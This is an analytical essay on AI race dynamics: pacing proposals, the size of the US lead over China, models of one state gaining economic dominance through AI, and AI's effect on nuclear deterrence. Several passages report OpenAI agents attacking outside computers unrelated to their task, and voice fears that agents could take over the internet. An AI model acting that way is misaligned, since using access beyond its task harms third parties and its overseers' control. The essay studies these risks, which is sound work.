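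If each actor has a 5% chance of a reckless release, the chance of at least one such release among *n* actors is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 10% for two actors and 40% for ten. This assumes that the actors err independently. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to err together, and the figure for ten would be closer to 5%.

In other situations, one actor is enough to prevent harm, so having more actors makes prevention more likely. Suppose a widely used program has a dangerous flaw and each developer has a 30% chance of finding and fixing it in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two developers and 97% with ten. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has this kind of protection in mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious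 ones.

The power to block something can be misused too. If any one of ten governments could veto a useful AI system, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the system would be blocked about 40% of the time. Whether it is better to have more actors therefore depends on what one of them can do alone. Fewer is better when any of them could release something that nobody can reverse, but more is better for finding flaws and raising the alarm.

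None of these calculations is based on the number of states. If two countries each have five capable laboratories, ten actors might publish something dangerous. Concentrating power in fewer states lowers the risk only if those states control their own laboratories.

### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. In the racing model, a larger lead also allows more safety. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With *e* = 1, its safety level equals its lead, which is as much precaution as it can take while staying level with a rival that takes none. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives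 a safety level of only 0.3, which still leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

Amodei reached nearly the same rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called on developers to improve AI more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. But as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed down more, he expects that Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the same risks and be able to dominate democracies militarily.

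Amodei wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it's safe, but he doesn't want them to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't act on their own or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

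The American lead is probably too short to provide that much time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's average of seven, because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Nine months is still less than the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he also wants tighter controls on chips and better security against theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, long before most of that widening would happen.

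However, a country that slows down by six months doesn't necessarily lose six months of its lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies had less to copy from American ones, they would slow down as well.

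American laboratories could also give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months. This estimate assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability holds and that China doesn't get more chips in the meantime.

Holding finished models back for testing would give up even less of the lead over China, since Chinese companies can't copy models they can't use. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before release would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it. But they wouldn't slow progress inside the laboratories, where some of the danger is. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in July were running on an unreleased research model, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

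The American lead over China is easily large enough for more modest precautions, such as testing and audits, but not for a delay of a year or more unless China slows down too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would reduce American companies' progress by 1 or 2%. Those companies had ten times China's compute at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that it is larger than Amodei believes.

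If the United States tries to widen its lead over China, China becomes less likely to restrain itself. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. In the racing model, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the hostility between the rivals, so a larger lead doesn't make the leader safer if hostility grows in proportion. If chip controls increased Δ from 0.3 to 0.45 but also increased *e* from 0.6 to 0.9, safety would stay at 0.5. Bauschard adds that a very large lead could provoke China to attack.

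A state in the lead also has to choose to use that lead for safety rather than for something else. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", which treats the lead as something to increase and never to give up for safety. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, notes that people who want the United States to race rarely explain what it should do once it is ahead. He also considers a race that ends without a decisive advantage. The United States might have more bargaining power than before, or expect to win a war but with heavy losses, and it would still have a rival to fear. A government in that position could always find a reason to say it was not yet secure enough to slow down.

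### Racing inside one country

Even a country with no serious foreign rival can have a race at home. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten the American lead. A lead over China gives Anthropic no time if OpenAI is only weeks behind. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic and accused the two of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

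In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

Concentration among states makes restraint easier in one way, because a single government can bind all the companies under its jurisdiction. If the leading developers were spread over ten countries, ten legislatures would have to pass compatible laws. Amodei's plan depends on this advantage. The first step, to which Anthropic has committed, is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, which would need an exemption from competition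 law. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November 2026 he went further and proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the September essay limited support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman backed pacing in general and promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Anthropic and xAI were raising money from investors who expected growth.

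Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think companies fighting for market share should police themselves. The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel, since rules that Anthropic can easily afford might ruin a new competitor. It also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. These objections are stronger against voluntary agreements than against a law with public inspectors, although large companies could try to shape a law too. Mowshowitz writes that under the current voluntary arrangements, evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

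Limiting the speed of AI development also requires a way to measure progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested one measure, the *perplexity* of its models, which is how badly they predict text they haven't seen (*AI #196* covers the proposal). American regulators could perhaps check such numbers inside American companies. Checking them in China would be much harder, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one running an existing model to answer questions.

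Companies also use the foreign rival as an argument against rules at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen later opposed AI safety regulation by calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk. The argument would be much weaker in a country with no close rival. As long as a rival exists, a country can lose its lead without having used it to improve safety, because companies persuade the government to let them go faster.

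### One project with no one to check it

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the best way to reduce the number of competitors is to encourage them to merge. If they all merged, the race would end. But the remaining project could still make a mistake, and no one else would have the knowledge or equipment to notice it.

Secret weapons programmes have made mistakes of this kind. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos were among the best physicists in the world and had strong reasons to predict the yield correctly. They expected about six megatons, but the bomb yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

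A second project could catch errors like this, but it could also make its own. Suppose a lone AI project has a 10% chance of building a system with a disastrous flaw. With two equally careful projects that never check each other's work, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 19%. If each catches 70% of the other's flaws in time, that risk falls to about 6%. They would need to catch about half of each other's flaws to keep the risk at 10%, or about two-thirds if racing made them careless and raised each one's chance of a flaw to 15%.

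Rivals probably catch fewer flaws than one would hope, because people trained in the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Something similar may be true of AI companies. Amodei writes that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

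A government that merged its AI companies could still pay a separate team to look for flaws. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos competition. But the same government funded both laboratories, and a government in a hurry can overrule both of its own teams, though not a laboratory in another country.

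## Could a leading state turn an AI lead into lasting economic dominance?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a state that led in AI might come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone. He presents the argument as speculative and leaves aside whether rivals would use force to stop the leader. It depends on AI making large economies grow faster than small ones, and on the leader keeping others from copying its technology.

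### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would still be eight times the size after a century of equal growth.

Davidson thinks AGI would end this pattern. A rich country today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture the people who run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

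Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is the number of years since the start, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. Suppose k is 0.001 and two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40. The larger initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
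|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

In this example, both blocs move along the same output curve, with the follower always 8.3 years behind. The leader has no better technology or policies. The lag produces a 50% difference in output at the start and a thirteenfold difference by year 16.

The equation gives infinite output shortly before year 17, so real growth would have to level off at some point, and the leader's final share depends on how fast growth gets before it levels off. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both economies eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

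Economies might double that fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of them did so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years. They also find that a $100,000 robot working five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year would pay for itself in less than six months. Davidson guesses that soon after AGI, physical capital, such as factories and machines, would double in about a year. But all these estimates assume that robots can do almost any physical job, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth so much.

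### Trade and the 50% threshold

Davidson first considers the objection that countries trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc has the advantage of size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to pull away alone, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can do without trade with everyone else.

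Davidson thinks the United States could come to dominate the world economy, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. America's share is already 25% and can't rise eightfold, so he applies the increase to the ratio between US output and the rest of the world's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output, which he rounds to about 70%. The same calculation would raise China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two-thirds.

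The arithmetic is right, but Britain's rise is weak evidence that the United States could reach 73% of world output. Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with only a twelfth of world output. A country that starts at 1% can grow eightfold relative to others without much affecting their shares. For the United States to reach 73%, the rest of the world's share would have to fall from 75% to 27%.

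A group of countries might pass the threshold more easily. Davidson gives the United States about 25%, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, the United Kingdom 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they have 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson supposes that ending trade would temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% of the smaller total. Because it could credibly threaten to stop trading, it might get a deal that let it pull ahead without doing so. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is especially plausible.

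In his equation, separating later delays the leader's explosive growth much less. If separation cut the leader's output to a third at the start, explosive growth would come in year 50 instead of year 17. If the same cut came in year 15, the delay would be only about three years. But the leader might lose more than everyone else. If its output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell from 40 to 25, it would no longer be the larger economy. The United States would run this risk if it separated from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which its chip supply depends on.

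Davidson finds a third objection, technological diffusion, the most convincing. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. A leader could try to stop the copying, but its own companies would want to sell their technology abroad. Each sale would benefit both buyer and seller while helping the buyer's country learn to make the product itself. To prevent this, the government would have to ban many profitable sales, including those to friendly democracies, which would make its own people poorer for a while.

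Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would turn an AI lead into lasting economic dominance. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies might, if it extended today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also thinks a small group might do so if it had seized power in the leading country.

The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent that could be used against the bloc's own members. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away, and that a shared ideology might hold a group of countries together. But America's allies would have good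 reason to worry. The United States has 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, almost half, so it would need to grow only slightly faster than its allies before it could outgrow them in the same way.

### Unclaimed resources and space

Even a country with 90% of world output might not keep that share. If technology has limits, the leader will reach them first and stop growing, and others will catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody owns yet. Most of these are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth.

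If each country took space resources in proportion to its economy, a leader with 90% of output would take 90% of them. This would make its lead permanent, because countries that later caught up in technology would find little left to claim. A country with 60% of output might also be able to take more than 90%, in which case space could create dominance as well as preserve it. Davidson doesn't try to settle whether this is possible, but he points out that other countries might resist if they expected it to leave them powerless, although the leader might reassure them by committing to respect their sovereignty.

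A country's ability to take resources in space depends more on its capacity to launch and build there than on its GDP. A country with 20% of world output but no suitable rockets would get nothing, so a leader with a few years' monopoly on cheap launches could take far more than its share of world output. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but governments still disagree about who may own resources extracted there.

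A leader would probably expand on Earth before it expanded into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could build solar farms on the high seas, buy exclusive rights to important minerals or file patents on an unprecedented scale. They calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much energy as people use now. If industry doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to grow a hundredfold, so other countries would have some time to negotiate over space before the leader ran out of room on Earth. They would have much less time if industry doubled every month.

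### A model with several feedback loops

Davidson's equation has one feedback loop, from an economy's size to its growth. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models several loops between a leading and a following bloc. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their AI technology (T), in how widely their economies have deployed it (D), and in the hardware they have to run it (H). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

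- **Technology:** dT/dt = aT + βD
- **Deployment:** dD/dt = ρT + bD − τ(D − H)
- **Hardware:** dH/dt = μY + cH

In the technology equation, *a* measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. If *a* is negative, followers catch up by copying, and a value of −0.14 means the gap halves in five years. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than others can copy it, as in an intelligence explosion. The term βD is what the leader learns from using AI more widely. When hardware is short, H replaces D in this term, because a developer can't learn from using AI that it lacks the hardware to run.

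In the deployment equation, better technology leads to wider use (ρ), while followers gradually adopt AI too (b, always negative). The τ term applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and it represents the shortage of chips, data centres or electricity. In the hardware equation, Y is the income gap. A richer leader can buy more hardware (μ), but followers build their own (c, also negative).

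When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if two conditions hold. The pull towards equality must outweigh any self-reinforcement in technology, so *a* + *b* must be less than 0. It must also outweigh the loop in which better AI and wider use reinforce each other, so *a* × *b* must be greater than *β* × *ρ*. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The gaps then close if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though followers are steadily copying the technology. A leader can therefore pull away even if its AI doesn't improve itself.

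A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it can also protect the leader's position. The leader uses its higher income to buy more of the scarce hardware, runs more AI on it, learns more and earns more. If this loop is strong enough, the follower can never afford enough hardware to catch up. If technology and deployment already reinforce each other, slow investment in other capital, such as factories, delays the widening of the gap but doesn't prevent it.

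A positive *a* always widens the gaps, because *b* is negative, so a × b is negative and can't be greater than β × ρ. The same holds when hardware is short, within the ranges Sytsma considers.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time choosing every parameter at random from a range. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment adjust either quickly or slowly. In about 20% of the runs, the blocs moved back towards equality. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. That would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

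Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about ten years on average to reach it. The hardware loop produced almost all the others. Sytsma found only two runs in which the loop between technology and deployment produced the gap alone, because hardware shortages usually limited a growing deployment lead.

He then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One set of policies, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies. Another, ecosystem containment, limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

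| Strong policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Gap averted, with self-reinforcing AI | Gap averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does badly against self-reinforcing AI because even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.5. Starting earlier helps, but strong denial still averts only about a quarter of these cases. Denial does much better without self-reinforcing AI, but that result comes from only about 80 runs.

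A country with a fifth of the leader's income would probably also struggle to enforce such a policy. A follower would need control over something the leader couldn't replace. A bloc that included Taiwan and the Netherlands would have that, but China on its own has little besides rare earths and other minerals.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, but this doesn't mean there is a 50% chance of one. Sytsma drew every parameter uniformly, making each value in its range equally likely, to explore what could happen under very different assumptions. He says his results are not forecasts.

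The range for *a* is −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it is positive. Any positive value makes the gaps widen, so about that share of the runs was certain to diverge before he ran the model. The blocs could converge only in the remaining runs, and they did so in slightly more than half of those.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, only 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who gave self-reinforcing AI progress a 10% chance would therefore put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at 13%, and someone who gave it a 50% chance would put it at 42%. These figures also depend on the ranges chosen for the other parameters. For example, Sytsma had no historical evidence for how strongly deployment and technology affect each other, so he let both β and ρ vary from 0 to 1.

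The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on an assumption about copying. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of this progress would matter for the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of that gain after others had copied the rest. If the leader kept only a tenth, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and only two-fifths of the range would be positive. The simulations therefore can't show whether self-improvement would outpace copying, because Sytsma had to assume how much of the gain the leader would keep.

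He also kept the parameters constant during each run. If followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model would level off at some very large size. He also assumed that AI would remain under human control and could replace human workers completely. If AI could replace workers only partially, a lead in deployment would become a lead in income at a different rate, but this wouldn't rule out a decisive advantage.

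### How fast would the technology spread?

Leading states have often failed to keep their technology to themselves. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorised how to build its spinning machines, then sailed to the United States in 1789. By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain.

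But that took more than a century, and technologies have usually spread much more slowly than AI. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. Chinese AI developers, by contrast, are only months behind American ones. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a chart showing that performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the chart alone made similar models much easier to build.

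He also gives an economic reason to expect diffusion. AGI would provide a huge amount of thinking, but people would still need factories, machines, raw materials and, at first, manual workers to use it. Most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, who would then build robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed, the German firms might keep most of the profit, but a single company could charge monopoly prices. A ban on such sales would cost the American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

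A company with a monopoly on the best AI might even try to outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Refusing sales that helped others catch up would be easier for a company than for a country. But Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before others caught up would have to double its capital every month to overtake them. He thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world this way, but that it's more plausible than it sounds.

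A country that can buy AI won't necessarily use it well. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries use its Claude models much more, and for a wider range of work. In India, for example, coding made up more than half of all use, compared with about a third worldwide. If countries that use AI more also gain more from it, the gap between rich and poor countries could start to widen again, as it did when electricity and the internal combustion engine spread. These figures cover only one company's products, and we can learn little from them about China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. But they suggest that AI could spread quickly among the leading economies while most other countries fell further behind.

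Even among the leading economies, an early lead may not last. In the simulations of *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States leads China in output as long as AI mainly assists human workers. Once AI can produce things independently, growth depends more on the number and ability of AI agents. China could then catch up if both keep increasing quickly there, though chip shortages could prevent that. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies, because they could reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules.

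Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, offers the strongest reply to the case for diffusion. He argues that spying and copying happen at human speed. If engineers need a year to take a foreign product apart and learn to make it, and the leader's technology is advancing 100 times as fast as it does today, the leader will make a century's worth of progress in that time. He also expects fewer leaks once AI does the research, because few people will know the secrets.

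Davidson answered that the followers would have AI to help them copy. Kokotajlo replied that this AI would be months out of date, which could make it far too weak during an intelligence explosion. Davidson agreed that this was plausible, but he expects followers to get AI about as good as the leader's once software progress slows, when factories might still have years of rapid growth ahead.

A simple model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes their disagreement clearer. The follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap each month by copying. Suppose the leader's research adds two points a month more than the follower's, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points, where copying closes two points a month and so offsets the leader's faster research. If research in both countries became 100 times as fast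 but copying didn't speed up, the gap would grow to 2,000 points, as Kokotajlo's argument implies. If copying also became 100 times as fast, the gap would stay at 20 points.

To dominate the world economy, a state with a large lead in AI has to turn it into a lead in factories and machines before others get similar AI. The United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's to go from a quarter of the world total to half. If it had six months and other economies didn't grow, its economy would have to double about every four months. If it doubled once a year, as in Davidson's guess for the period soon after AGI, its share would reach only 32%. If it doubled every month, its share would be over 95%. A lead of a few months therefore matters much more if factories can multiply within months than if that takes years.

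### What would a larger lead at the start change?

In Sytsma's model, the blocs converged in about 20% of runs whether the head start was three months or two years. But the longer head start raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62% when investment was fast, and from 39% to 58% when it was slow. Whether a gap grows or shrinks in his equations depends on the strength of the feedback, not the size of the gap, so a larger initial gap only means that a growing gap reaches a hundredfold sooner. Whether the gap is growing therefore matters more to a follower in this model than how large it is.

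In Davidson's argument, starting size can decide who wins, because only a bloc with more than half of world output can cut itself off and still outgrow the others. But a narrow majority would be fragile. In his equation, with k at 0.001, a bloc that starts with 51% of output is only about ten months ahead of one with 49%, while a bloc that starts with 60% is more than eight years ahead. A follower that saved two years by copying would overtake the 51% bloc but not the 60% bloc.

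If Davidson is right, the distribution of economic power before AGI matters a great deal. A state or bloc that already had 60% of world output could let some of its technology leak and still increase its lead. A state that starts with a quarter must first use its lead in AI to gain a majority, and other countries can make that harder by trading with one another. Any large economy that joins the leader's bloc makes a majority easier to reach and leaves the countries outside the bloc with a smaller market.

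## Could a leading state dominate by force, and would rivals attack to prevent it?

A state that outgrew all the others would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, but the United States can't invade it without risking the destruction of cities. Whether an AI lead could become military dominance over other great powers therefore depends mainly on whether AI could stop them from retaliating. Rivals might attack the leader even if AI couldn't stop them from retaliating, because they would have to decide before knowing whether it could.

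### What protects a nuclear-armed state

Nuclear deterrence relies on *second-strike forces*, the weapons a country could still launch after a surprise attack. The United States keeps its weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single kind of attack could destroy them all. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that move and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said an attacker could defeat such forces by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the communications that leaders would use to order a launch, or shooting the missiles down in flight.

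The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would make any of these reliable. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so size and wealth mattered a great deal. Fearon compares such wars to wrestling matches, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and it cares most about its own survival.

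This protection has limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take territory from countries that lack them, or take territory of minor importance from countries that have them. A leading state might therefore dominate much of the world by force while Russia and China remained independent.

### Could AI find or stop a rival's weapons?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming attack on a great power has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only one country had such AI, it could pay for projects that no rival could afford to counter.

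Missile defence is his main example. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can always overwhelm the defences by building more missiles. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage and could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

A tenfold saving looks optimistic, judging by Pimpale's own figures. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% or 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still account for 31% to 51% of the original total. Production costs would have to fall by 68% to 80% for the total cost to fall tenfold. Pimpale does expect them to fall, because much of the price of a component such as a satellite's star tracker pays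 for design and testing.

Countermeasures could also restore the old ratio. Suppose each missile released ten cheap decoys that the defence couldn't distinguish from the warhead. The defence would then need eleven interceptors, which at $100,000 each would cost slightly more than the missile. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could also deliver its warheads by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, partly as a hedge against future American defences. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate.

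Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Pimpale expects satellites to detect the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, after which underwater drones could follow them. Winter-Levy replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that the search would take an enormous number of drones, some in waters that the rival controls. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years. However, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

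An attacker would need to be right about nearly every weapon at once. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden missiles, and the failures were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. Missile defences that stopped 90% of the survivors would raise the chance of escaping retaliation to about 90%. Two inadequate methods could therefore be much more dangerous together. But a single mistake in interpreting sensor data could leave many weapons intact, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation against the real target. A president would have to trust that an AI system had located every weapon, and even a 90% chance of escaping retaliation would leave a one-in-ten chance of losing cities.

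Cyberattacks have similar limits. Governments can keep launch systems disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon thinks any disruption would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored its communications.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't let any state disarm its rivals. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), automated warfare would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and the methods the superpowers developed over decades to manage nuclear risk have no equivalent yet for AI more advanced than people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI advisers might favour escalation, or that an enemy might manipulate them.

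The two sides disagree mostly about how much time a threatened country would have to respond. Given enough time, it could add decoys, move its weapons or build new kinds. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that such changes can take years. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a submarine might be obsolete before it was launched. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusion.

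The attacker would also need years to build satellites, drones and interceptors, and its rivals could watch many of the launches. A reliable disarming strike is therefore unlikely soon after an AI breakthrough, even if AI designs the weapons quickly. It is harder to rule out once a leading state has had automated factories for several years and its rivals have none.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

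A *preventive war* is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead to war.

Such wars are puzzling because fighting is wasteful. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave each at least what it could expect from a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why they may fail to reach one. The state that is growing stronger can promise to share, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem arises when power shifts greatly in a short time.

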